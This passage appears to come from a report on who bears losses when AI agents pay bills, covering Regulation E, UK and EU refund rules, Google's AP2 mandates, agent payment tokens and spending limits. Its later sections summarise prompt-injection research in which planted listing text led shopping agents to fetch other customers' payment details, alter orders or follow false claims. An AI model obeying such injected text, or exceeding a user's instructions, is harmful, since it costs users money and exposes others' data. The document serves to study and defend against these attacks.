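| A thief uses a stolen card | $50, or up to $500 after a late report | At most $50 | Settled |
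| The agent misreads a $180 bill | Probably $1,800, less what the company returns | Probably the same | Fairly clear if the tenant shared a password; otherwise unsettled |
| Prompt injection leads the agent to pay an impostor | Probably $1,800 | $50 or $1,800, depending on apparent authority | Unsettled |
| The agent pays after the tenant told the bank to stop it | $0 | $0 | Clear in the rules, but untested with AI agents |
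| The bank sends $1,800 when the instruction was for $180 | $0 | $0 | Settled |

Apart from the question of authority, a bank could argue that the tenant benefited from the payment on the misread bill, because the tenant owed $180 of the $1,800 and can normally get credit for the rest. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder had accepted $25 a month to let somebody else use the account. The court held that, because of this benefit, the cardholder could not call the other person's spending unauthorised. The tenant's best remedy is to ask the electricity company for the money.

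To stop an agent, the tenant has to tell the bank, because withdrawing permission in the agent's app alone does not end the access-device exception. A phone call or letter counts as notice even if the right employee never sees it. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) added that the bank must have a reasonable opportunity to act, unless the law provides otherwise. If the agent has the tenant's password, the tenant should change it too, because the bank may be unable to recognise the agent's payments.

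If the bank gets the amount wrong, Regulation E's separate rules on errors apply. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Citi's online user agreement (2026) also accepts liability, with some exceptions, for transfers that it does not complete in the correct amount. These rules do not help if the agent entered $1,800, because the bank then sent the amount it was instructed to send.

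### Whether the access-device exception covers AI agents

To refuse a refund for the misread bill or the payment to the impostor, a bank would rely on four claims:

1. The agent, or the company that runs it, is a "person".
2. The tenant furnished this person with an access device.
3. The exception applies even if the agent did something the tenant never asked for.
4. The tenant had not told the bank to stop the agent.

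If all four are true, the payment was not unauthorised and the tenant bears the whole $1,800.

The first claim looks weak, because software is not a "person" under either Regulation E or the open-banking rule. But the bank can argue that the company running the agent is the "person". That would be harder to argue if the tenant had downloaded a free model and run the agent on a laptop, with no company involved.

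Even then, the tenant might not get a refund. A payment is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it. If the agent is just a tool, like a web browser, the bank can argue that the tenant initiated the payment. The tenant could therefore lose whether the agent is a person or a tool. The tenant may do better to accept that the agent's maker is a person and dispute the second claim instead.

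That claim is strong if the tenant shared a password. The regulation's definition of an access device includes a "code, or other means of access", and Wells Fargo's agreement includes usernames and passwords. But the bank issues an access token to the agent's software. The regulation describes an access device as something the *consumer* may use to make payments, and the tenant cannot use a token that works only for the agent. A court might therefore find that the exception does not apply to tokens.

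If so, delegation would give the tenant better legal protection than sharing a password. The $50 and $500 levels do not apply to unauthorised payments that involve no access device, so a tenant who reported one in time would owe nothing. But this would also give banks a reason not to issue payment tokens to agents. The tenant would still have to show that the agent had no actual authority, which is easier if the instruction was "pay $180" than if it was "pay my electricity bill".

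The third claim has good support in the commentary, which makes customers liable for a co-worker who exceeds their permission. The rule seems to exist because the customer, not the bank, chose the co-worker. The same is true of an agent, especially if the bank advised against using one. One objection is that a criminal, rather than the agent, caused the payment to the impostor. But if a swindler had fooled the co-worker into paying, the customer would probably be liable too.

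The tenant has a much better case if the hidden instruction makes the agent reveal the password and the attacker then logs in and takes $1,800. The tenant furnished the password to the agent, not to the attacker, who had no authority. This looks like an ordinary payment with stolen login details, for which the tenant's share of the loss is normally $50 or $500.

### What banks, lawyers and consumer advocates make of it

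Goodwin considers liability between customer and bank "largely settled". In its view, a user who hands login details to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or had notice that the user had withdrawn permission. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, is less certain. It asks whether giving an agent access to an account counts as providing an access device, and what happens if someone compromises the agent. The association's members would gain from a clear answer against the customer, so its doubts carry some weight. Panellists in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* also treat who absorbs the loss as an open question.

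Goodwin is probably right about shared passwords and honest mistakes by the agent. Its conclusion is less convincing for access tokens, which it does not discuss separately, and for cases where an attacker steals a password from the agent.

The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for low-income consumers, took part in the association's 2025 symposium on agents, but the event's rules kept participants' comments anonymous. The center has long argued that banks should also protect customers whom criminals trick into making payments themselves. It supported the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill that would have extended refund rights to these customers, but Congress did not pass it. The bill covered people who were deceived, so it would have helped the tenant only if deceiving the agent counted as deceiving the tenant.

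The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that the industry write private rules for agent payments, as the card networks did for cards. It does not ask for immediate legislation.

### Banks change their terms

In November 2026, several banks added terms to their customer agreements on who bears these losses. Citi's new section on AI agents treats everything an outside agent does in an account as authorised by the customer. This includes misread instructions and actions beyond what the customer allowed, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". If the agent leaks the customer's login details, Citi also treats anything other people do with those details as authorised.

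*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), drawing on a TechCrunch report, states that PNC changed its terms in the same week and that Citizens sent customers a similar warning. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is milder. From 24 November, the bank "may" treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer.

These terms cannot cancel the customer's rights under Regulation E, including the limits on how much of the loss from an unauthorised payment the customer must bear. Citi's clause on leaked login details is therefore doubtful where an attacker uses them to take money from a consumer's account. The clause on the agent's own mistakes is safer for the bank, because the access-device exception may already put that loss on the customer.

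The terms may still discourage customers from making valid claims. A tenant who reads that every payment is "authorized by You" may not know that the bank has to prove it. The bank could struggle to do so, because it may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). But if the access-device exception applies, the bank needs to prove only that the tenant gave the agent the password, whatever the tenant asked the agent to do.

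Citi's section does not apply to AI agents that the bank itself provides. The tenant could therefore lose $1,800 if an outside agent misread the bill, but would not face this added risk with the bank's own agent. This may be reasonable, because Citi can't test every outside agent as it can its own software. It also gives customers a reason to prefer the bank's assistant to a competitor's.

On 7 December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents treat customers unfairly. US law bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance. In 2024 the CFPB warned that putting unenforceable terms in a consumer contract could be deceptive. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the ban remains, and regulators could use it against a bank that claims more in its terms than Regulation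 E allows.

### Claims against the agent's provider

If the bank owes nothing, the tenant can try to recover the money from the company behind the agent. Goodwin believes these claims are the main legal risk, because no statute settles whether the company is liable.

Under agency law, a human agent who ignores instructions generally has to compensate the person they act for. To use this rule, the tenant would need to show that the AI agent's provider took on the role of agent. The provider could reply that it only supplied software. US courts had not applied agency law to autonomous AI systems by October 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed. Unlike that chatbot, which spoke for the airline,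 the tenant's agent acts for the tenant.

Goodwin expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A digitally signed mandate could be useful evidence. Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. A company that follows these rules avoids Visa's penalties, but customers can still sue it.

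The tenant could also argue that the agent was a defective product. But product liability mainly compensates for injuries and damaged property, and US courts often reject such claims when the only loss is money.

Contract terms are another obstacle. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 of the $1,800. Many providers also require arbitration and bar customers from suing as a group. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium therefore doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against providers.

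The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, has a rule for errors in automated transactions. It applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, meaning a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The individual can undo the transaction if:

- the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error;
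- the individual promptly reports the error on learning of it;
- the individual returns what they received and has not benefited from it.

Businesses cannot contract out of this rule. It would help a tenant who mistakenly typed $1,800 into the electricity company's automated payment page, if the page did not let the tenant check the amount. It fits the misread bill much less well, because the agent, not the tenant, made the error. Even if a court treated the agent's error as the tenant's own, a simple confirmation page would probably defeat the claim. Any claim under the rule would also be against the electricity company, as the other party to the transaction.

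### Refund rules in the UK and the EU

UK and EU law has no equivalent of the access-device exception. A payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. If a thief used a lost or stolen card, the customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU.

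The customer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they deliberately or through gross negligence failed to protect their security details. A bank could use this rule against a tenant who gave an agent a password. The tenant is safer with a licensed payment initiation provider, which the law expects customers to use. If the provider causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the tenant and then recovers the money from the provider.

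None of this helps a London tenant who approves a £1,800 payment in the bank's app after the agent misreads a bill, because the tenant consented to that amount.

The UK also protects customers who are tricked into authorising a payment. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse these customers up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost. The bank may deduct up to £100, so a tenant tricked into sending £1,800 would get back at least £1,700. The scheme covers bank transfers within the UK but not card or international payments. The bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning, unless the customer was vulnerable.

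The EU has no general right of this kind. Its planned Payment Services Regulation would make banks refund customers when a fraudster has posed as their bank. The rule would not cover a fraudster who posed as the electricity company.

### A deceived agent and a deceived customer

The UK scheme applies when a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades *the consumer* into paying. If the agent finds a counterfeit bill and passes it to the tenant, who reads it and approves the payment, the claim should be valid because the fraudster has deceived the tenant.

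The case is harder when the agent completes the payment by itself because of hidden text that the tenant never saw. A bank could argue that the fraudster deceived only software, not a consumer. But the tenant left the decision to the agent, and the fraudster got the money by misleading the decision-maker. Similarly, under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud in English criminal law by making a false statement to a machine, although the reimbursement scheme is worded differently.

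The bank would also struggle to keep its position consistent. To show that the payment was authorised, it has to treat the agent's decision as the tenant's own, but it would then have to argue that deceiving the agent was not deceiving the tenant. If the agent's decision was not the tenant's, the tenant did not consent and can instead claim a refund for an unauthorised payment. The tenant therefore has a good argument either way, whereas in the US both ways of classifying the agent tend to favour the bank.

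The exception for gross negligence could still defeat the claim. Suppose the bank displays a warning that the account may belong to a fraudster, and the agent dismisses it without telling the tenant. The bank would have to persuade the ombudsman or a court that the tenant was grossly negligent in ignoring a warning only the agent had seen.

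## Signed payment mandates and what they prove

Refund disputes often depend on what the customer told the agent to do, and the bank usually has no record of it. A mandate is a signed record of what the customer allowed the agent to buy or pay. Shops and payment companies can check it before any money moves, and either side can produce it in a later dispute.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed public design for such mandates. Google announced it in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The alliance's head, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents' purchases need human authorisation and limits that other parties can verify cryptographically.

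### Checkout Mandates and Payment Mandates

AP2 uses two mandates for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. The payment companies therefore don't need to see what the user bought.

Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one finalised purchase. An open mandate authorises a future purchase if it meets machine-checked constraints, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees.

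| Mandate | What it records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The items and shops the user allows | The shop |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | One finished order | The shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on the amount, payee, card or date | The wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed Payment Mandate | One exact payment | The wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

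Version 0.1 of AP2 used different names for its mandates. An Intent Mandate recorded what the user wanted, a Cart Mandate recorded the chosen goods, and a Payment Mandate authorised the payment. Several security tests use these older names, even when they test the newer software.

The wallet, which AP2 calls the credential provider, holds the user's card details and releases a payment token for an approved purchase. The payment processor charges the card on the shop's behalf. The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", an approval screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, so that prompt injection cannot make it display one amount and sign another. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, also requires every check on a mandate to run on ordinary code, even if the shop uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

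### Paying the bill with the tenant present

Suppose that the tenant's electricity company, City Electric, accepts AP2 payments, and that the tenant has a debit card for the checking account. The payment would go as follows:

1. The agent asks City Electric for the November bill. The company returns a checkout for $180 and signs it with its own digital key.
2. The agent chooses the debit card from the tenant's wallet and drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the checkout, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches.
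3. The approval screen shows the tenant the company, the amount and the card. The tenant approves with a face scan or something similar, and the screen signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet. The wallet checks the signature and releases a token for this payment.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to City Electric, which checks that the hash matches the checkout it signed.
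6. City Electric's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, then charges $180.
7. City Electric returns a signed receipt for the order, and the processor returns one for the payment.

If the agent tried to use this approval for an $1,800 payment, the hashes would not match and the payment would fail. The agent is also less likely to get the amount wrong, because the $180 comes from the company's signed checkout rather than from the agent's reading of an email.

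The impostor is harder to stop because, if a counterfeit bill sends the agent to the impostor's website, the impostor can issue a checkout and sign it with its own key, and every hash will match. The tenant's best protection is the name on the approval screen, or the card network's refusal to accept the impostor as a merchant.

The value of the tenant's signature also depends on who holds the key. AP2 allows the tenant to sign with a key tied to a digital credential from a trusted issuer. It also allows the company that makes the agent to collect the tenant's approval on its own screen and sign with its own key, which it must keep out of the agent's reach. Even so, in a dispute between the tenant and that company, a signature from the company's key is weaker evidence of what the tenant approved.

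### Buying while the user is away

An open mandate lets the agent finish a purchase when nobody is there to approve it. AP2's documentation gives the example of a limited-edition pair of sneakers. The user will pay up to $200, and the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it understands the user to want. On the approval screen, the user signs an open Checkout Mandate for one pair of these sneakers from one named shop, and an open Payment Mandate for up to $200, payable only to that shop. Both mandates name the agent's key, so a thief cannot use them without it. They expire after an hour.
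2. The user leaves. The agent puts the sneakers in a cart, and the shop signs a checkout for $199.
3. The agent drafts closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open one it relies on.
4. The wallet checks that $199 is within the limit and that the payee is the permitted shop, and releases a token.
5. The shop checks that the order contains the right item in the right quantity. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order, charges the card and issues a receipt.

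If the price were $201, the wallet would refuse the payment. A wallet or shop that does not recognise a constraint must treat it as failed rather than ignore it. It can also return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase personally.

### What the constraints can limit

A Checkout Mandate can restrict the shops and the items. A Payment Mandate can restrict the payee, the card or other payment method, the amount of each payment, the total, the dates and the number of payments. For a year of electricity bills, the tenant's open Payment Mandate might include:

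```
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 20000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [{ "id": "city-electric", "name": "City Electric" }] },
  { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
    "frequency": "MONTHLY", "max_occurrences": 12 }
]
```

The maximum is in cents, so 20000 means $200. These fields do much the same work as a British variable recurring payment.

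The documentation is less settled than this suggests. It defines the amount limit in whole cents, but its example is 100.50. It does not specify cents for the total budget, and the example there is 1000.00. If a developer entered 20000 as a $200 budget and a wallet read the number as dollars, the tenant would have approved $20,000. The rule for checking items also doesn't yet support using one open Checkout Mandate for several orders, so it is unclear how a single approval would cover twelve bills.

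Duplicate payments are another weak point. Suppose the tenant signs an open mandate for one payment of up to $200, and a misled agent uses it for two $180 payments at the same moment, each within the limit. Under AP2, the agent's software should not sign a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first, and it should keep those receipts where the language model cannot alter them. Wallets, networks and processors may refuse overlapping payments, but this rule does not require them to. Requiring the wallet to keep count of payments would be safer, because AP2 treats the agent itself as a possible attacker.

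### Other ways to limit an agent's payments

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, uses a shared payment token. The user approves a purchase in an app such as ChatGPT, and a payment company issues a token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until an expiry time. The payment company refuses any charge above the maximum, and the seller never receives the card number. The token limits the payment much as a closed Payment Mandate does, but it does not include a list of goods signed by the user, so it is weaker evidence of what the user agreed to buy. The seller handles returns, and the usual card rules apply if the token draws on a card.

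Visa and Mastercard issue agent tokens, which replace the card number and work only for a particular agent. The user can set conditions such as a maximum amount, and the network or the bank that issued the card can decline a payment that breaks them. A stolen token is therefore much less useful than a stolen card number. Card protections still apply, but it is still uncertain how they treat a payment by an agent that exceeds its instructions.

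In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, an open standard it developed with Google for recording what the user authorised. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes it as proof for settling disputes after a purchase, not as a way of preventing them. The record could also help prevent disputes if the network checked the recorded limits before approving the payment.

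x402, an open standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is for payments in stablecoins. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that exact amount to that address, with a short expiry time, and the stablecoin's program on the blockchain refuses any payment that differs from what the wallet signed. But x402 does not itself cap the total of many payments, so the wallet software has to do that. It has no chargebacks either. A buyer who paid the wrong seller has to ask that seller for the money back.

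| Scheme | Fixed in advance | Who enforces it | Refund rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | An exact purchase, or constraints on a later one | The shop, wallet, processor and sometimes the card network | Those of the payment method |
| Shared payment token | Seller, maximum amount and expiry | The payment company | Usually card rules, plus the seller's returns policy |
| Visa and Mastercard agent tokens | The agent, plus any limits the user sets | The card network and the card issuer | Card rules |
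| x402 | Exact amount, recipient and expiry of each payment | The stablecoin's program; the wallet for any total | No chargebacks; the seller must agree to a refund |

Any of these would stop the agent from sending City Electric $1,800 instead of $180 if somebody had set the right limit beforehand. The difference between them matters more when the payee is wrong. A tenant who paid the impostor by card could at least ask the card issuer to dispute the charge, but with x402 they would have to ask the impostor to return the money.

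Some of these schemes can work together. For instance, AP2 has sample software for both cards and x402. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, and McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes one effort to connect protocols. EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, is also developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information today.

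### Does a valid mandate show what the user wanted?

AP2's documentation describes a mandate as proof of the user's intent and presents it as an answer to agents that misunderstand or invent things. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A valid signature shows that the user approved the contents of the mandate.
2. The shop and the payment companies check that the purchase matches the mandate.
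3. Therefore, the purchase is what the user wanted.

The signature is good evidence for the first step if the key is secure and the approval screen accurately shows what the user is signing. The second step is mostly arithmetic and comparison, which ordinary code does well. But the conclusion also requires the mandate to match what the user wanted, and an agent drafts the mandate after reading product descriptions, emails and web pages written by other people. When the user is present, the approval screen shows the product the agent chose, but it need not show a cheaper product the agent rejected or explain why the agent rejected it.

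Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 and catalogued 48 threats. They sorted these into five families:

- misleading an agent about what should go into a mandate (10 threats);
- making an action appear to come from somebody else (9);
- tampering with the software and services that an agent trusts (13);
- reusing an approval or mixing up the details of a transaction (9);
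- leaving gaps in the records (7).

Eight of the threats received a high-risk rating in at least one AP2 setup. Eight independent experts later rated a sample of the threats by the same method, and their severity levels matched the original ones in 111 of 120 ratings.

One demonstration shows how a signed limit can be broader than the request. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The seller's catalogue states that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent's software turns this into an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money. Another part of the agent should have flagged this, but a careless update had loosened its rules. The user sees the higher ceiling described as headroom for the checkout, and signs. The seller then charges $80 for the $50 camera,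 and every check passes.

Aviv and colleagues suggest that the approval screen should reject a mandate whose ceiling is higher than the user's own limit. It should also reject a mandate with no permitted payee unless the user explicitly agreed to that. This seems sensible, provided that the user's limit reaches the screen without passing through the language model first.

Other demonstrated attacks do not depend on the contents of the mandate. In one, a fraudster with a stolen card runs the shopping agent and falsely reports to the wallet and the processor that the cardholder has completed an extra security check. In another, a payment platform stores approvals for many shops together, and one shop obtains a payment token that belongs to a rival's customer.

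Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their demonstrations show that the attacks can work if developers make certain choices, but not how common those choices will be in real deployments.

### Tests on misled shopping agents

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, ran an early test on version 0.1. They built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with honest product descriptions, the results matched the request. They then planted instructions in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of these, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

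In a separate test, a malicious user tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' information. The agent revealed it in two of ten trials and partly attempted to in three more.

The ranking result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the agent never put an irrelevant product first when the descriptions were honest. The data result is much less precise. With two successes in ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Debi and colleagues also tested only one model on one shopping task, and an agent that ranks a product first may not buy it.

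Louck and colleagues ran much larger tests on Google's sample software for version 0.2. In all of them, a dishonest seller controlled the text of a product listing and the user was honest. They tried three attacks:

- **Fetching another person's payment details.** The listing contained an instruction to look up a different customer's payment methods. The agent did so in 45 of 50 trials (90%).
- **Changing the order.** The listing contained an instruction to alter the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price. This worked in 28 of 50 trials (56%).
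- **Making a false claim.** The listing stated something untrue about the products, such as that the cheaper one was no longer available. The agent recommended the more expensive product in 66 of 90 trials (73.3%).

These percentages are not comparable. The attacks that used instructions ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small, inexpensive model that the sample software uses by default. The 73.3% success rate for false claims comes from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the rate on the older model was only 23.3%. Louck and colleagues also improved the wording of the instructions over three rounds, in which the attack on payment details succeeded in 32%, 60% and then 90% of trials. The results show what a persistent attacker could achieve against a weak model, and a typical shopper's risk is probably much lower.

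Larger models were not reliably more resistant to false claims. These claims succeeded 23.3% to 73.3% of the time against the 17 Google models tested, 41.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 1.2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure applies only to this attack, but it shows that a model can resist it. All three companies have since released newer models, so the rates may already be out of date.

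When the researchers pasted a false claim into the chat, Google's consumer assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. It never recommended that product without the false claim. The assistant's defences seem to have covered text from the user but not text from a seller's page, where a shopping agent is more likely to encounter an attack.

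### Why a false claim is harder to stop than an instruction

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in a product listing, because a listing has no legitimate reason to contain them. Louck and colleagues found that recent Claude Opus models followed instructions to promote a product in only 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 trials. Two of xAI's Grok models followed them more than half the time, so this training is far from universal.

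A seller's false claim can mislead a shopping agent without containing any command the agent could ignore. The agent needs what sellers write about stock, sizes and replacement models, so it can't disregard all of it. If a cheaper product really has been discontinued, recommending its successor helps the buyer. The agent can tell whether a seller's claim is true only by checking it against another source.

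Claude Opus 5 did something like this. It asked the seller to confirm availability, suggested a different product, or declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company, followed instructions in 7 of 90 trials but acted on false claims in 9 of 32. The two sets of tests used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the explanation.

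A false claim also leaves no trace in the signed record. An altered order may contain an item the user never saw or a price that differs from the listing, but an order based on a false claim contains a real product at its advertised price, and the mandates match it. In the electricity-bill case, a payment page might falsely claim that ordinary payments will arrive late this month. An agent that believed it might choose a $15 express service and pay $195. The payment would still go to the correct payee and be under the tenant's $200 limit.

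### AP2's reply that constraints limit the damage

AP2's security documentation calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and tells developers to treat every language model as a potential attacker. It argues that the constraints still keep the worst-case harm "strictly bounded", because ordinary code checks them after the model makes its choice.

This argument is good where it applies. If the tenant's open mandate allows one payment of up to $200 to City Electric, and the wallet enforces it, then even an agent that an attacker fully controls cannot send $1,800 to a stranger, however clever the attack is. But somebody has to set constraints that match what the user wanted. The camera buyer asked for a $50 limit, but the enforceable limit was $80.

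Version 0.2 came with two sample shopping agents. The one that buys when the user is absent sets a list of permitted payees and a range of amounts. The one that buys when the user is present sets no constraints, and the software treats an empty list of constraints as having no violations. Louck and colleagues ran their attacks on the agent without constraints.

When the user is present, AP2's closed mandates already contain the exact amount and payee, and the user approves them before the payment. Constraints are mainly for purchases the user will not see. A user who is present is therefore protected by reading the approval screen, and the argument that damage is bounded does not cover someone who approves a bad purchase without noticing.

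Louck and colleagues also took manipulated orders from tests on 27 models and checked them against the constraints that the other sample agent uses:

- The list of permitted payees blocked all 634 orders that sent the money to a different seller.
- A limit equal to the advertised price blocked all 534 orders with an inflated price. In these, the seller charged $401.35 for a product listed at $349.
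- The same limit blocked none of the 597 orders with an unwanted extra item, because their totals stayed at the advertised price.
- A tight limit blocked all 567 orders in which the agent had switched to a more expensive product, but a generous limit for that type of product would have let them through.

Constraints therefore work well only against the harms they describe. They also don't protect the other customer's payment details, because the agent looks up payment methods before it has an order, when there is no mandate to check the request against. Google's security team accepted this leak as a moderate-severity bug and had begun working on a fix.

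### The proposed A-VIP defence

Louck and colleagues propose A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), a set of additional checks that leaves the choice of product to the agent but covers three other parts of the purchase.

This design protects payment details by preventing the agent from choosing which customer's details to request. The wallet identifies the customer from the login session and issues a single-use token for that session, order and seller. An instruction to look up another customer therefore has no effect.

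A-VIP protects the order by saving a copy of what the seller displayed and comparing the signed order with it. It rejects an item that was not on display, a changed price, a quantity larger than the user requested, or a total that does not add up. It also rejects a payment to anyone other than the seller that displayed the product.

In the tests, these checks blocked both kinds of attack that relied on instructions and did not reject any legitimate orders. This result is credible because the checks compare exact values and don't try to judge whether a text is malicious. A-VIP also has a text scanner that does try to judge this, and when attackers rewrote their instructions to avoid it, 79% of those meant to alter an order got past it. The exact-value checks need no language model and add only about 20 milliseconds to a typical purchase.

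The exact checks do nothing against false claims. Louck and colleagues tried them on 68 orders in which a false claim had worked, and the checks accepted all 68. A-VIP therefore also asks the user to confirm if the user has not set a budget and the agent chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule caught all 68 orders.

A-VIP also interrupted people who wanted the more expensive product. Of 24 such legitimate requests, it asked for confirmation on all 16 that came without a budget and on none of the eight that had one.

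Louck and colleagues recommend stating a budget to avoid these questions, but a budget weakens the protection against false claims. If a user sets a budget of $200 and the cheapest suitable product costs $120, a seller could use a false claim to steer the agent to a $199 product, and A-VIP would not prompt the user, who has already authorised that much. The rule also does not catch a dishonest seller that matches the cheapest price, and it depends on the user reading the question before agreeing.

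A-VIP would help the tenant if City Electric's page showed a $180 bill and the signed order included a $15 fee that wasn't on the page. It would not help if a counterfeit bill had sent the agent to the impostor's page, because the impostor would show a $180 bill and collect $180, so the order would match the saved copy.

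## Spending limits and reversibility

A signed mandate protects the customer only if its contents match what the customer wanted. Spending limits and reversible payments are cruder safeguards, but they still help when the agent misreads a bill or an attacker controls it. A limit caps how much money can leave the account, and reversibility affects how much of it the customer can recover. The bank or payment company must enforce both, rather than leaving this to the agent.

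### Types of limit

A bank or card company can limit an agent's spending in five ways:

- per payment, by refusing any payment above a set amount, such as $200;
- per period, by refusing payments once the total for the day or month reaches a set figure;
- by payee, by allowing payments only to the companies on a list;
- by number, by allowing only so many payments in a period;
- by balance, by giving the agent a separate account that holds only what it needs.

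British variable recurring payments already combine the first three, and the constraints in an AP2 mandate can add the fourth.

Between them, those four limits can stop the $1,800 mistake, the payment to the impostor and extra payments that nobody asked for. A separate balance limits the damage from all mistakes, though it does not prevent any particular one. It can also help when the agent logs in as the customer, because it restricts the agent to a small amount of money even if the bank cannot tell the two apart. For this to work, the separate account needs its own login, since one password often opens all of a customer's accounts at a bank.

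### The worst-case loss

The worst-case loss is the most an agent could move before someone notices and stops it. For payments, it is:

```
W = min(B, T × min(P, n × c))
```

In one day, an agent can move at most the per-payment cap times the number of payments it can make, or the daily cap if that is lower. The worst-case loss is this daily maximum times the number of days until someone notices, up to the balance the agent can reach.

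Suppose the tenant's account holds $5,000, the bank caps each payment at $200, the agent can make ten payments a day, and the tenant notices after three days. Without a daily cap, the agent could move $2,000 a day and empty the account before the tenant notices. A daily cap of $300 reduces the worst-case loss to $900. If the agent can reach only a separate account that holds $400, the worst-case loss is $400, with or without the daily cap.

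A cap per payment does little to limit losses without a daily cap. Halving it to $100 would still leave $3,000 at risk. Software can make far more than ten payments a day, so it is safest to treat the number of payments as unlimited unless the bank enforces a limit. With the $300 daily cap, noticing the problem sooner reduces losses more than lowering the cap per payment. A tenant who noticed after one day would lose at most $300.

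The formula gives too low a figure if the inputs are chosen carelessly. A three-day period that starts at noon includes parts of four calendar days, so a $300 daily cap that resets at midnight would allow $1,200 instead of $900. Wages that arrive during that period add to B. If the separate account refills automatically from the checking account whenever it runs low, it no longer limits the loss to $400.

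*APEX* (2026) presents a design for agents that pay for online services and shows that payments accepted under a single budget cannot exceed it in any budget period, whatever the agent requests. The proof assumes that the system checks every payment before settling it. A system that checked two simultaneous payments against the same unspent total could still approve both and exceed the budget.

Without a spending limit, an agent can lose as much money as a seller asks for. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes a server that requests more than the agent's operator authorised, and an agent that pays because no rule prevents it. It proposes a limit per request and another per day, with software that blocks any payment that would exceed either.

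People with several agents need a spending limit that covers all of them. Three agents with a daily cap of $300 each could move $2,700 in three days. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes that companies keep a running total of their agents' irreversible actions and check it before allowing another. It warns against treating the agents' risks as independent, since a single prompt injection can lead many agents to take the same irreversible action. This could happen to one person's three agents if they all read the same mailbox.

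### Separate balances and virtual cards

American Banker reports that Robinhood, a US brokerage, launched agent accounts in May 2026. These accounts hold money apart from the customer's other funds and let the customer set firm spending limits. The customer decides how much to put in and, under the company's terms, is responsible for the agent's orders.

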